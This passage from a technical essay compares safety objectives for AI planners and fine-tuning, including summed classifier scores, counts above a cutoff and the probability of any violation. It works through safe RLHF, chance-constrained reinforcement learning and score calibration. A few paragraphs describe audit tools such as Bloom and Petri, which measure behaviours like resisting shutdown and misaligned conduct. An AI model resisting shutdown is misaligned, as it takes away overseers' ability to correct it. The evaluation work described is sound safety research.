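When scores lie between 0 and 1, no case can contribute less than zero to the sum, so a safe case can't cancel an unsafe one. A planner can still accept a higher score on one case to lower the score on another. It would replace two payments scored 0.5 each with one scored 0.9 and one scored 0.05, because the sum falls from 1 to 0.95. That is the right choice if all violations do equal harm. Anyone who objects to it needs a further reason, such as that one customer would bear nearly all the risk.

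*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows how far this trading can go in fine-tuning, further training that can make a language model less safe. The paper proves that whenever ατ is less than μ, a share α of cases can score above a threshold τ while the average stays at or below μ. For example, if the average may not exceed 0.05, then 6 per cent of responses could score 0.83 and the rest zero. But by the earlier bound C ≤ S/τ, the share above 0.8 could not exceed 6.25 per cent. A limit on the average therefore restricts high scores, but more loosely than a designer might assume.

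They propose directly limiting the share of cases above the threshold. A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and in practice they replace it with a sloping function. For each safety example, they measure how much fine-tuning has reduced the log-probability of the desired safe response. With the settings in their main experiments, the penalty is ten times that reduction, or zero if the probability has risen. Their constraint then limits an average of positive parts, the same kind of quantity that Peng and colleagues use.

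Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend using the average score. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". This is a remark on their objective, not an experimental finding, but an example elsewhere in the paper helps explain it. When asked how a character in a book might pick a lock, a model answers that it isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this response 0.80 and classes it as unsafe. A strict rule for every response would forbid it because of one false alarm, but that error would hardly affect an average over many responses.

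That point counts more against the exact constraint than against the algorithm of Peng and colleagues, which limits the influence of a single false alarm by averaging over a batch and capping the penalty weight λ. Pandit and colleagues average the costs first and then penalise max(average cost − d, 0), whereas Peng and colleagues apply the maximum to each cost before averaging. With costs of −10 and +5 and d = 0, the first method would give a penalty of zero and the second an average of 2.5. The cost model of Pandit and colleagues could not produce these costs, because it learns from safe and unsafe labels alone and its outputs lie between 0 and 1.

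Another variant accounts for uncertainty about the average, since a model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck and exceed it on new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) make the limit stricter during training by adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to the average. They then test the finished model on prompts they had set aside. If a high-confidence upper bound on the average cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

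In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4 per cent of the time, so the result supports the guarantee but doesn't show that the true rate is far below 10 per cent. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it covers only the average cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone. Adding a constant to every cost leaves all comparisons unchanged, so this training doesn't set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

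Work from 2026 has moved further from the average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the complaint about compensation and trains one model whose users can choose how much weight to put on rare, severe outputs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, measure the improvement at each position, and require the weighted sum of these improvements to reach a set amount. Equal weights correspond to the ordinary average, and putting more weight on the highest costs emphasises the worst responses.

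As written, however, the constraint counts positions where costs get worse as zero. Suppose half the reference model's responses have a cost of −1 and half +1, while half the new model's have a cost of −11 and half +15. The average rises from 0 to 2, which would break Safe RLHF's limit. The new constraint includes the improvement of 10 on half the responses and leaves out the rest, so with equal weights the new model would satisfy it if the required improvement were 5 or less. Putting most of the weight on the highest costs would avoid this.

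### A thousand small scores

A plan of 1,000 steps that score 0.002 each has a summed score S of 2.0, while a plan of one step that scores 0.9 has an S of 0.9. Minimising S therefore selects the single step, even though it will probably be a violation and each step in the long plan is very unlikely to be one. The other two objectives favour the long plan. It has no steps over a cutoff of 0.5, and if violations are independent, its chance of any violation, V, is 0.86, slightly below the single step's 0.9.

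If 0.002 is the actual probability that a step breaks the rules, the sum correctly measures expected harm. The long plan produces two violations on average, and the short plan produces fewer than one. The steps look harmless only because people judge them one at a time. A company that made a million such payments should expect 2,000 to break the rules.

But 0.002 may be the lowest score the classifier gives. Many classifiers never output zero, and their training may not have taught them to distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 100,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the long plan has an expected 0.01 violations and is ninety times safer than the short one. The two plans have the same expected number of violations at a rate of 0.0009 per step. The choice therefore depends on a difference of about 0.001 in each score, which would not matter for any single payment.

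Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured scores that were too high on harmless material. Han trained a model that answers questions about images, limiting the average probability of harmful help and the average probability of refusing a legitimate request to 0.10 each. On responses to harmless requests, the scorer put the average probability of refusal at 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. Across 100 responses, the scores would add up to 18 refusals instead of two. Training kept raising the penalty on refusals in response to this overestimate, and 7.6 per cent of responses to adversarial test prompts were harmful. When Han rescaled the scores used for the limits to match the labelled rates, without reversing their order, that figure fell to 4.8 per cent.

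If every plan has the same number of cases, a constant excess adds the same amount to each sum and the ranking doesn't change. This holds in Safe RLHF, with one score per response to a fixed set of prompts, and in reinforcement learning with episodes of fixed length. When plans differ in length, the excess is added at every step, so the planner favours shorter plans. For example, 200 routine payments at a floor of 0.002 have a sum of 0.4, so a planner would combine them into one unusual transfer that scores 0.3. It would also skip useful precautions. Confirming a supplier's bank details might lower the risk of a payment from 0.004 to 0.003, but if the confirmation is itself a step that scores 0.002, the total goes up.

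Dividing the sum by the number of steps removes the penalty on long plans, but it lets a planner lower its score by adding low-scoring steps. A plan with a single step scored 0.9 averages 0.9. Adding nine pointless steps scored 0.002 each lowers the average to about 0.09, even though the dangerous step is still there. Subtracting the floor of 0.002 from every score avoids this, but if those small scores reflect real risk, it leaves out two expected violations in a thousand-step plan.

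A designer can check whether the true violation rate is below the break-even point of 0.0009 by labelling a sample of the lowest-scoring cases. If the rate were exactly 0.0009, a sample of about 3,300 would contain no violations only 5 per cent of the time. A clean sample of that size would therefore be fairly strong evidence for the long plan, while a clean sample of 100 would be almost no evidence.

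## The case for counting cases above a cutoff, and how the cutoff is chosen

A thousand steps at the classifier's lowest score can make up most of the total score, but they add nothing to the count of cases above the cutoff. A designer who thinks low scores are mostly noise may therefore prefer the count.

A cutoff also restores the yes-or-no predicate that circumscription started from. If Ab(x) is true exactly when x scores at least the cutoff τ, each plan has a definite set of abnormal cases, and a designer can compare those sets by inclusion or by size. Other methods need a yes-or-no predicate too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a prompt has some property. The program needs a test that every response either passes or fails. For toxicity, a cutoff supplies this test,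 and a response fails if the classifier Detoxify gives it, or any opening part of it, a score of 0.5 or more.

A count is also easy to audit. If a planner reports three payments over the cutoff, an auditor can open those three and decide whether each one breaks the rules. A summed score of 0.95 does not identify particular payments. To check it, the auditor would have to label many payments and compare the number of violations with the summed score.

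Finally, monotone rescaling of the scores does not change the count, as long as the designer rescales the cutoff too. For example, squaring the scores keeps their order and changes a cutoff of 0.5 to 0.25. Plans A, B and C still have counts of 1, 0 and 1, but their summed scores change from 0.90, 1.35 and 0.95 to 0.81, 0.61 and 0.32, so Plan C now has the lowest sum instead of Plan A.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models that read images and text to label content as safe or unsafe. The score was the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" as the first word of the answer, averaged over 15 wordings of the question. They recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. On a second benchmark, recalibration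 clearly improved the scores as probabilities. But when they chose separate cutoffs for the original and recalibrated scores on the same training data, 17.4 per cent of safe inputs were over the cutoff in both cases. The curve keeps the scores in order, so the matching cutoff picks out the same inputs.

### Are low scores noise?

The argument for ignoring low scores depends on the classifier. Weng and colleagues chose cutoffs that put at most 5 per cent of safe training images above the cutoff. On test images from the same benchmark, 6.0 per cent of safe images but only 29.7 per cent of unsafe ones had averaged scores above it. In a thousand such images, about 381 would be unsafe. The count above the cutoff would be about 150, of which 113 would be unsafe and 37 safe. An auditor who opened only those images would miss the other 268 unsafe ones.

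High scores are not always reliable either. Gemma 3, one of the models tested, mislabelled about a quarter of the test images when given the wording that produced probabilities of middling quality. In 94.5 per cent of those errors, it put a probability above 0.9 on its answer.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a cutoff. It describes an Anthropic tool for measuring how often a language model shows a given behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as resisting being shut down. The tool then generates scenarios, runs the model through them and has a judge model score each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7. If every model gets the same number of runs, this rate ranks models in the same order as a count of those runs would. The tool also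 reports the average score.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. The scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and agreement was most consistent for low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10). Anthropic says in its announcement of the tool that agreement at the extremes matters most because researchers often use a cutoff. This is true if most runs score well away from 7. But a run that the judge scores 6 and a person would score 7 still changes the rate, and a sample of 40 transcripts from 12 behaviours can contain only a few such runs.

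They also repeated each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied little between repeats when a scenario's average was very low or very high, and a lot when it was in the middle. This is partly because an average of 5.5 can come from a mixture of ones and tens, while an average of 1.5 leaves little room to vary. Still, the same scenario can fall on either side of the cutoff from one run to the next. These flips partly cancel out over a hundred runs, but not for a planner that scores a plan only once.

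### What a rate leaves out

Two models with the same elicitation rate can have quite different average scores. In one test, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to show a quirk they call contextual optimism. In Bloom's summary of the 50 runs, 60 per cent of the scores were between 1 and 3 and 24 per cent were between 7 and 9. If the remaining 16 per cent were between 4 and 6, the average could have been anywhere from 2.9 to 4.9 while the elicitation rate stayed at 24 per cent.

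The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores 6 in all of a hundred runs, and another scores 1 in ninety runs and 7 in ten. The first has no runs over the cutoff and an average of 6, while the second has 10 per cent of its runs over the cutoff and an average of 1.6. A developer worried about rare, serious failures would prefer the first model, but one who thinks a 6 is nearly as bad as a 7 would prefer the second.

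Anthropic's broader audits mostly seem to use averages. In a 2025 comparison of its models with OpenAI's, Anthropic plotted the judge's average score over all interactions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool that checks for many kinds of behaviour, gives each model an average between 0 and 1 for each kind. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, lists scores that also look like averages, such as 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

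Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other, because their absolute size depends on how many of the test scenarios could bring out the behaviour. An elicitation rate has the same limitation, so a rate of 10 per cent in scenarios written to provoke a behaviour is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Moving the cutoff

The count depends on a number that somebody has to choose. For Plans A, B and C, the choice of cutoff can make any of the three the winner:

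| Cutoff | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Lowest count | After breaking ties by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.04 | 1 | 3 | 11 | Plan A | Plan A |
| above 0.04, up to 0.45 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Plans A and C | Plan A |
| above 0.45, up to 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Plan B | Plan B |
| above 0.55, up to 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Plans B and C | Plan C |
| above 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three | Plan A |

Plan B is chosen only when the cutoff falls within a range 0.10 wide. At a cutoff of 0.4, the counts for Plans A, B and C are 1, 3 and 1, so Plan B is the worst. At 0.6, the counts are 1, 0 and 0, and Plan B loses the tie-break to Plan C.

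Ties are common because a count takes only whole values. Breaking them by the summed score always leaves a single winner here and, as shown earlier, guarantees a pointwise-minimal one. But it also lets the low scores that the cutoff was meant to exclude affect the result. At a cutoff of 0.4, Plan A beats Plan C on the tie-break because Plan C's ten small payments add 0.40 to its sum. If they had scored 0.034 each instead of 0.04, Plan C would have won. The tie-break also depends on how the scores are scaled, since squaring them reverses the order of these two plans.

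A designer who wants to keep that protection can break ties by comparing the plans' highest scores, then their second highest, and so on. This rule uses only the order of the scores and also guarantees a pointwise-minimal winner, but it gives different answers from the sum. It would choose Plan C at a cutoff of 0.4 and Plan B at 0.6.

A count with a cutoff of 0.5 also treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as equally bad. If two plans are otherwise alike, the tie-break favours the one with 0.51 because its sum is lower, but the tie-break applies only when the counts are equal. The planner therefore still prefers a thousand payments at 0.49, with 490 expected violations, to one payment at 0.51. Lower cutoffs can also misrank plans whose scores are above the cutoff. At 0.1, the planner prefers one payment at 0.99 to two payments at 0.11, although the two together have an expected 0.22 violations.

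The third objection is that the count has no useful gradient for training, which is why Entesari and Fazlyab replaced it with a sloping function. A planner that picks from a list of finished plans doesn't need a gradient, because it only compares their totals.

Many reinforcement learning methods can also minimise the count without differentiating the classifier. Each case adds a penalty of 1 if its score is at or above the cutoff and 0 if it is below, and the learner can treat the total like any other penalty. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish between outputs on the same side of the cutoff. If every response the learner tries scores between 0.6 and 0.9, a cutoff of 0.5 gives them all a penalty of 1, with no indication that 0.6 is closer to acceptable.

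### A cutoff from costs

People usually justify a cutoff by what the system will do with a case that reaches it. Suppose a violation costs the company £1,000 if it goes through, and a clerk can review a payment for £100 and will always find and stop a violation. Let p be the probability that a payment breaks the rules. Sending it without review costs £1,000 × p on average, and reviewing it costs £100. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the company should review payments that score 0.1 or more and send the rest.

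The general formula uses the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let c_false be the cost of acting on a case that was fine, and c_miss the cost of failing to act on a violation, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false from mistakes, and not acting has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Acting is at least as good when

p ≥ c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

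In the example, c_false is £100, the cost of an unnecessary review. An unreviewed violation costs the company £1,000 but saves the £100 review, so c_miss is £900. A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, so the cutoff is 100/(100 + 900), or 0.1. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cutoff would be 0.5.

The formula needs calibrated scores, because it compares a score with a ratio of real costs. Weng and colleagues choose their cutoffs to limit false alarms, which requires only labelled safe cases. Bloom's cutoff of 7 out of 10 is a point on a scale of how strongly a behaviour appears, so it doesn't correspond to any ratio of costs.

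This cutoff is optimal for deciding whether to act on a single case, but the plan with the fewest cases above it is not necessarily the best plan. When the company reviews every payment at or above 0.1, the expected cost of a payment is £1,000 × p below the cutoff and £100 at or above it. Plan A costs £100, Plan B costs £300, and Plan C costs £500, because its ten small payments go through unreviewed at an average loss of £40 each. Plans A and C both have a count of 1 at this cutoff, although their expected costs differ by £400. Similarly, twenty payments at 0.09 have a count of 0 but an expected cost of £1,800, eighteen times that of Plan A.

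The count measures part of the cost because it is the number of reviews. If the company is short of the clerk's time and losses below the cutoff are negligible, minimising the count is the right objective. Otherwise, the planner should add the expected losses from unreviewed payments.

We often don't know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but in the example a rough estimate would do. The counts stay at 1, 3 and 1 for any cutoff above 0.04 and up to 0.45, which covers every case in which a miss is between 1.3 and 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

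### Averaging over cutoffs

A designer who can't justify one cutoff could average the count over several. If we average over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight, the result is the summed score. To see why, write C(t) for the count at cutoff t and take one case with score s. The case is counted at every cutoff from 0 up to s and at none above it, so it contributes 1 over an interval of length s and 0 over the rest. Its total contribution is s. Adding up the cases gives

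∫₀¹ C(t) dt = Σ sᵢ = S

Plan C's count, for example, is 11 for cutoffs up to 0.04 and 1 from there to 0.55, and 11 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.51 is 0.95, the same as its summed score. Minimising the sum is therefore the same as minimising the expected count when the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Most designers know more than that. Suppose the cutoff is uncertain and F(x) is the probability that it is at most x. A case with score sᵢ is counted when the cutoff is at most sᵢ, which has probability F(sᵢ). Expected values add, so

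expected count = Σ F(sᵢ)

If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, F is 0 for scores below 0.3, 1 for scores above 0.7, and (s − 0.3)/0.4 in between. Plan A's payment is certain to be counted, so its expected count is 1. Each of Plan B's payments is counted with probability 0.375, so its expected count is 1.125. Plan C has the lowest expected count, 0.625, because its largest payment is counted with probability 0.625 and its small ones never are.

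With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, the midpoint of that range, Plan B has the lowest count. But its three payments all score 0.45, so a slightly lower cutoff would make them all abnormal. For ranges centred on 0.5, Plan B has the lowest expected count as long as the range extends less than 0.1 on each side. At 0.1, Plans B and C tie with an expected count of 0.75. Plan C is best for wider ranges, until the range covers almost all of the interval from 0 to 1 and Plan A becomes best.

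Like the expected count, the chance of a count of zero is a reasonable summary. With the cutoff ranging from 0.3 to 0.7, that chance is 62.5 per cent for Plan B and 37.5 per cent for Plan C. Plan B has the higher expected count because it has three abnormal payments when it fails, while Plan C has one. If all that matters is having no payment over the cutoff, Plan B is still better.

Choosing F lets a designer move gradually between the count and the sum. A steep F is close to a count with a fixed cutoff, and a straight line from 0 to 1 gives the sum. A smooth F also solves the gradient problem. For example, F(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 0.5)/w)) rises smoothly around 0.5, and a smaller w makes it steeper. Training on this smoothed count minimises the expected count under an uncertain cutoff. Random error in the scores has a similar effect to uncertainty in the cutoff, because an error of 0.05 in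 either direction may move a payment's score across a fixed cutoff, just as shifting the cutoff by 0.05 might.

The any-violation probability fits the same pattern when violations are independent. Its penalty for a case, −ln(1 − s), is the integral of 1/(1 − t) over cutoffs t from 0 to s. A cutoff of 0.9 therefore gets ten times the weight of a cutoff near 0, whereas the total score weights all cutoffs equally.

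The choice of cutoff therefore hardly matters for some pairs of plans. If one plan's count is no higher than another's at every cutoff, the first plan is at least as good on the sum, on the expected count for every possible F, and on the any-violation probability under independence. A designer can check this by plotting both counts against the cutoff to see whether the lines cross. They cross for every pair among Plans A, B and C.

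### Testing a cutoff

Wadhwa and colleagues tested how much their results depend on Detoxify's cutoff. In BEAVER's main experiments, a prompt is "risky" for a model if the program can prove that more than 10 per cent of the model's responses would be toxic. In an earlier version of the experiment, they used 318 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and counted the risky ones at four cutoffs:

| Model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
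|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that no model changes "risk band". The largest change is 42 prompts, or 13 per cent of the total, for Llama-3.1-8B. The cutoff doesn't affect the choice of least toxic model, since Qwen3-4B has the lowest count at every cutoff, but it can change the order of the others. Gemma-3-12B has the highest count of risky prompts at the first three cutoffs, but at 0.8 Qwen2.5-14B has three more.

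The definition of a risky prompt accounts for some of this stability. If 60 per cent of a model's responses to a prompt are toxic at a cutoff of 0.4 and 30 per cent at 0.8, the prompt is risky at both cutoffs. A count of toxic responses could therefore change much more than a count of risky prompts. The program also counts only the prompts it can prove risky within a limited computing budget. For Llama-3.1-8B it used the whole budget on every prompt, so the true numbers could be higher.

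A cutoff chosen on one dataset can produce many more false alarms on another. Weng and colleagues set cutoffs for 5 per cent false alarms on UnsafeBench, a collection of images, and applied them unchanged to HoliSafe-Bench, where each item is an image with a question. Averaged over the seven models, between 16.2 and 19.5 per cent of safe items were over the cutoff, depending on how the scores were computed. The highest figure came from scores calibrated on UnsafeBench, so that calibration did not prevent the problem. The rate also varied widely between models, from 2.6 to 27.0 per cent with the uncalibrated average over 15 wordings.

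An error of this size can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose one plan makes 100 payments that are all in order, and another makes 20 that are in order and 10 violations that are sure to exceed the cutoff. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the expected counts are 5 and 11, so the planner chooses the first plan. With a rate of 17.4 per cent, the expected counts are 17.4 and about 13.5, so it chooses the plan with ten violations.

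A small sample is enough to detect this problem. Of a hundred payments from the new material that a clerk has confirmed are in order, about 5 should be over the cutoff if the old rate still holds, and about 17 if it has risen to 17.4 per cent. Resetting the cutoff on those payments would bring false alarms back to roughly 5 per cent, but measuring how many violations the new cutoff misses would also require a labelled sample of violations.

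## The case for minimising the probability of any violation

Some harm happens in full at the first violation. Suppose a bank closes the company's account if any payment breaks the rules, and the closure costs the company £10,000 however many payments broke them. A plan's expected cost is then £10,000 times V, its any-violation probability, which is £9,000 for Plan A, £8,336 for Plan B and £7,008 for Plan C. This uses the same reasoning as the expected-harm argument for the sum, but counts the harm once for the whole plan, which makes Plan C the cheapest instead of Plan A.

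Chen and colleagues make a similar case for robots and vehicles. A controller can behave unsafely in every run and still meet a limit on the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, if the amount in each run is small enough. They consider such limits unsuitable for a self-driving car because a single collision with a pedestrian is unacceptable.

The earlier agent, which is unsafe for all 100 steps on 1 per cent of its trips, averages one unsafe step per trip. So does a controller that is unsafe for a single step on every trip. The sum therefore ranks them equally, but the agent has a V of 0.01 and the controller a V of 1. If one unsafe step is enough to ruin a trip, the controller ruins a hundred times as many trips.

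A limit on V is also easy to state, because the designer only has to decide which states are safe and what chance of leaving them is acceptable. A general limit on summed cost needs a cost for every situation and a threshold for the total, and Chen and colleagues say that finding good values requires time-consuming tuning for each new problem. Most of this advantage disappears if every unsafe step has a cost of 1.

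### Adding up the log costs

Under independence, the plan with the lowest V is the one with the lowest total of −ln(1 − pᵢ) over its cases. Writing the logarithm as a series shows how these costs differ from the raw scores:

−ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …

When p is small, nearly all of the penalty comes from the first term, which is the score itself. The later terms matter more as p grows, and the penalty increases without limit as p approaches 1. Plan A's payment at 0.9 adds the same penalty as about 56 payments at 0.04, compared with 22.5 under S.

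If the score of every step is known in advance, a planner can use an ordinary shortest-route algorithm with −ln(1 − p) as the length of each step, because these lengths add up. This stops working when chance determines which steps the plan will include. Suppose one plan leads with equal probability to a payment scored 0 or a payment scored 0.9, while another always leads to a payment scored 0.5. The first plan has the lower V, at 0.45 against 0.5, but its average length is greater, at 1.15 against 0.69. The planner therefore has to average the probabilities of no violation, because averaging the lengths would lead it to choose the wrong plan.

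### When does the first violation happen?

There is also an exact formula that doesn't assume independence. Put the cases in order, and let hₜ be the chance that case t is a violation given that all the earlier cases were in order. A clean plan has to get past every case in turn, so

V = 1 − Π(1 − hₜ)

In the earlier example, twenty payments each score 0.05. If they all rely on one doubtful authorisation, h₁ is 0.05 and every later hₜ is 0, because once the first payment turns out to be in order, so are the rest. The formula then gives a V of 0.05. If exactly one of the twenty invoices is a forgery, h₁ is 1/20, h₂ is 1/19, and so on up to h₂₀, which is 1 because the last invoice must be the forgery if the first nineteen payments are in order. The formula then gives a V of 1.

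A classifier that scores each payment alone gives 0.05 every time in both examples and is perfectly calibrated in both, so better calibration can't fix the problem. The classifier would need to take the earlier payments as input and estimate the chance of a first violation, which it wasn't trained to do.

A designer could train it for that task on labelled plans, using each plan up to and including its first violation. Later cases contain no information about hₜ. If violations are common, few plans will reach the later steps without one, so the estimates for those steps will be the least reliable.

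The alternative is to estimate V directly by simulating the whole plan many times and counting the clean runs. If V were 1 per cent, 299 clean runs in a row would happen slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so seeing them would be good evidence that V is below 1 per cent. This approach needs a realistic simulator and a reliable way to recognise a violation, but no score for individual steps.

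With good estimates of hₜ, a planner can again work backwards from the end:

best chance of staying clean = the maximum, over available actions, of (1 − h) × (expected best chance afterwards)

Here h is the chance of a first violation at this step, and the expectation assumes that the step is clean. The planner's description of its situation must include everything about the past that affects later risk, such as which suppliers it has already paid. The planner doesn't need a plan for what to do after a violation.

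### What a limit on the sum costs

In control theory, a limit on V is called a joint chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues describe two ways researchers have made it manageable. Some assume that the system follows known linear equations. Others limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which also limits V because V ≤ S, but is stricter than necessary.

Chen and colleagues work out how much reward a controller can lose because of the extra strictness. Suppose a run has T + 1 steps and V may not exceed δ. Then at most a fraction δ of runs contain unsafe steps, and each of those runs contains at most T + 1 of them, so the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ(T + 1). With 100 steps and a δ of 0.05, any controller that meets the limit on V averages at most 5 unsafe steps per run. Averaging at most 0.05 is enough to guarantee that a controller meets the limit.

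Write R_V for the best expected reward when V is at most δ, and R_sum for the best expected reward when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. Their Theorem 1 is

R_sum ≤ R_V ≤ R_sum + λ* × δT/(T + 1)

where λ* is the rate at which the best reward rises when the designer slightly loosens the strict limit, measured as a required share of safe steps. The first inequality holds because the limit on V allows every controller that the strict limit allows. For the second, consider the looser limit of δ(T + 1) unsafe steps. Moving to it from the strict limit lowers the required share of safe steps by δT/(T + 1), and the reward rises by at most λ* for each unit. This step assumes that the learner can represent every possible controller. Neural networks can only approximate that, which adds an error to the upper bound.

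A made-up example shows that the theorem's bound can be well above the true loss. An agent can take a slow route that is always safe or a fast one worth 10 points more, but on the fast route it has a 5 per cent chance of spending 20 of its 100 steps in an unsafe area. If V may be as high as 0.05, the agent can always take the fast route. The strict limit allows an average of only 0.05 unsafe steps per trip, and the fast route averages one, so the agent can take it on only one trip in twenty. It then scores 9.5 points less on average than if it always took the fast route. Compared with the slow route, the fast one gains 10 points and lowers the expected share of safe steps by 0.01, so λ* is 1,000 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 49.5 points, about five times the true loss.

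The loss could be zero in other problems, since the theorem gives no positive lower bound. The two limits are the same when δ is 0. The upper bound often shrinks as δ gets smaller, but not always, because λ* can grow as the limit becomes harder to meet.

### Training on whole runs

To train a controller by gradient methods, a learner needs to know how a small change in its behaviour would change V. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived what they believe is the first explicit formula for this. If the agent starts in a safe state,

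gradient of the chance of a clean run = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and G is 1 if the whole run is clean and 0 if it isn't. After a clean run, the learner makes every action in that run more likely. After any other run, it makes no update for safety.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action only by the rewards that come after it. Here the learner scores every action by the whole run, because an agent that hits an obstacle at step 3 can't reduce V by driving well at step 50. This matches the objective, but learning is slow when clean runs are rare. If only one run in a hundred is clean, the learner gets no safety update from the other ninety-nine.

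In the later paper, Chen and colleagues replace G with a weight for each step. The weight is 0 if a violation has already happened, and otherwise it is the estimated chance of avoiding one for the rest of the run. The learner can then learn from the earlier steps of a run that fails near the end. They call the two versions of this method SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic. The new weights have the same average as G and vary less, but the proof leaves out the factor ∇ log π, so it doesn't establish that the whole gradient estimate varies less.

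Besides a case-by-case score, a planner needs an estimate like the one in SPG-Actor-Critic. In a test where an agent had to cross a map with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues used the agent's distance to the nearest obstacle to predict whether it would stay safe for the rest of the run. The prediction came from an S-shaped function with two fitted parameters.

Their main problem is to maximise reward while keeping V at or below δ, which is different from minimising V. If δ is 0.05, a controller with a V of 0.04 beats one with a V of 0.01 whenever it earns more reward. A penalty weight λ connects the two problems:

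maximise expected reward + λ × (chance of a clean run)

With a very large λ, this comes close to minimising V and using reward only to break ties. With a smaller λ, the learner accepts a higher V for enough extra reward. A fixed λ doesn't generally give the same solution as the limit on V, so the algorithm adjusts λ during training. With δ at 0.05, each run without a violation lowers λ by 0.05 times the step size, and each run with a violation raises it by 0.95 times the step size, so λ stops drifting when one run in twenty contains a violation.

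### Results in simulation

In the obstacle test, Chen and colleagues trained agents with different fixed penalty weights, rewarding some for each safe step and others for the chance of a clean run. At the same level of safety, measured as the share of 500 runs that were entirely clean, the agents rewarded for the chance of a clean run earned more reward overall. This is their most direct comparison of the two objectives, because both groups had the same kind of controller and learned by similar gradient updates.

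They also used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly on a pad. Without a safety limit, the lander learned the task but often flew fast, so they defined a safe run as one in which its speed always stayed below 0.9. They trained each method ten times, tested each trained lander on 200 landings and aimed for 95 per cent clean runs:

| Method | Clean runs | V |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 84.3% | 0.157 |
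| Limit on the sum | 89.0% | 0.110 |
| Limit on V, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% | 0.067 |
| Limit on V, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% | 0.047 |

Only SPG-Actor-Critic reached the target. It also varied least across training runs and earned a reward close to that of the unrestricted lander. SPG-REINFORCE earned about the same reward as the method that limited the sum, but more of its runs had no violations.

Because V ≤ S, a controller that satisfied the strict limit on the sum would have at least 95 per cent clean runs. The trained landers had 89.0 per cent, so they either failed to meet that limit or were given a looser one. Their result doesn't rule out reaching 95 per cent with a limit on the sum.

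The last comparison used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tests for safe reinforcement learning. DDPG is a standard learning algorithm, and DDPG-Lagrangian adds a limit on summed cost. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and evaluated each result five times:

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 safety (%) | CarGoal1 reward | CarGoal1 safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
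| DDPG, no limit | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian, limit on the sum | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| SPG-Actor-Critic, limit on V | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

SPG-Actor-Critic has higher average reward and safety than DDPG-Lagrangian on both tasks, but most of the ranges overlap. On PointGoal1, the average rewards differ by 1.13, while each method's reward varies by about 6. The clearest difference is in reward on CarGoal1. The table doesn't define "safety", which could mean the share of clean runs or the share of safe steps.

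The spreads for CarGoal1 are unusually large. A safety of 89.38 ± 29.81 is almost exactly what we would get if nine of the ten trained controllers were about 99.3 per cent safe and the tenth was never safe. If that is what happened, one failed training run accounts for nearly all of the ten-point gap in safety between DDPG-Lagrangian and SPG-Actor-Critic.

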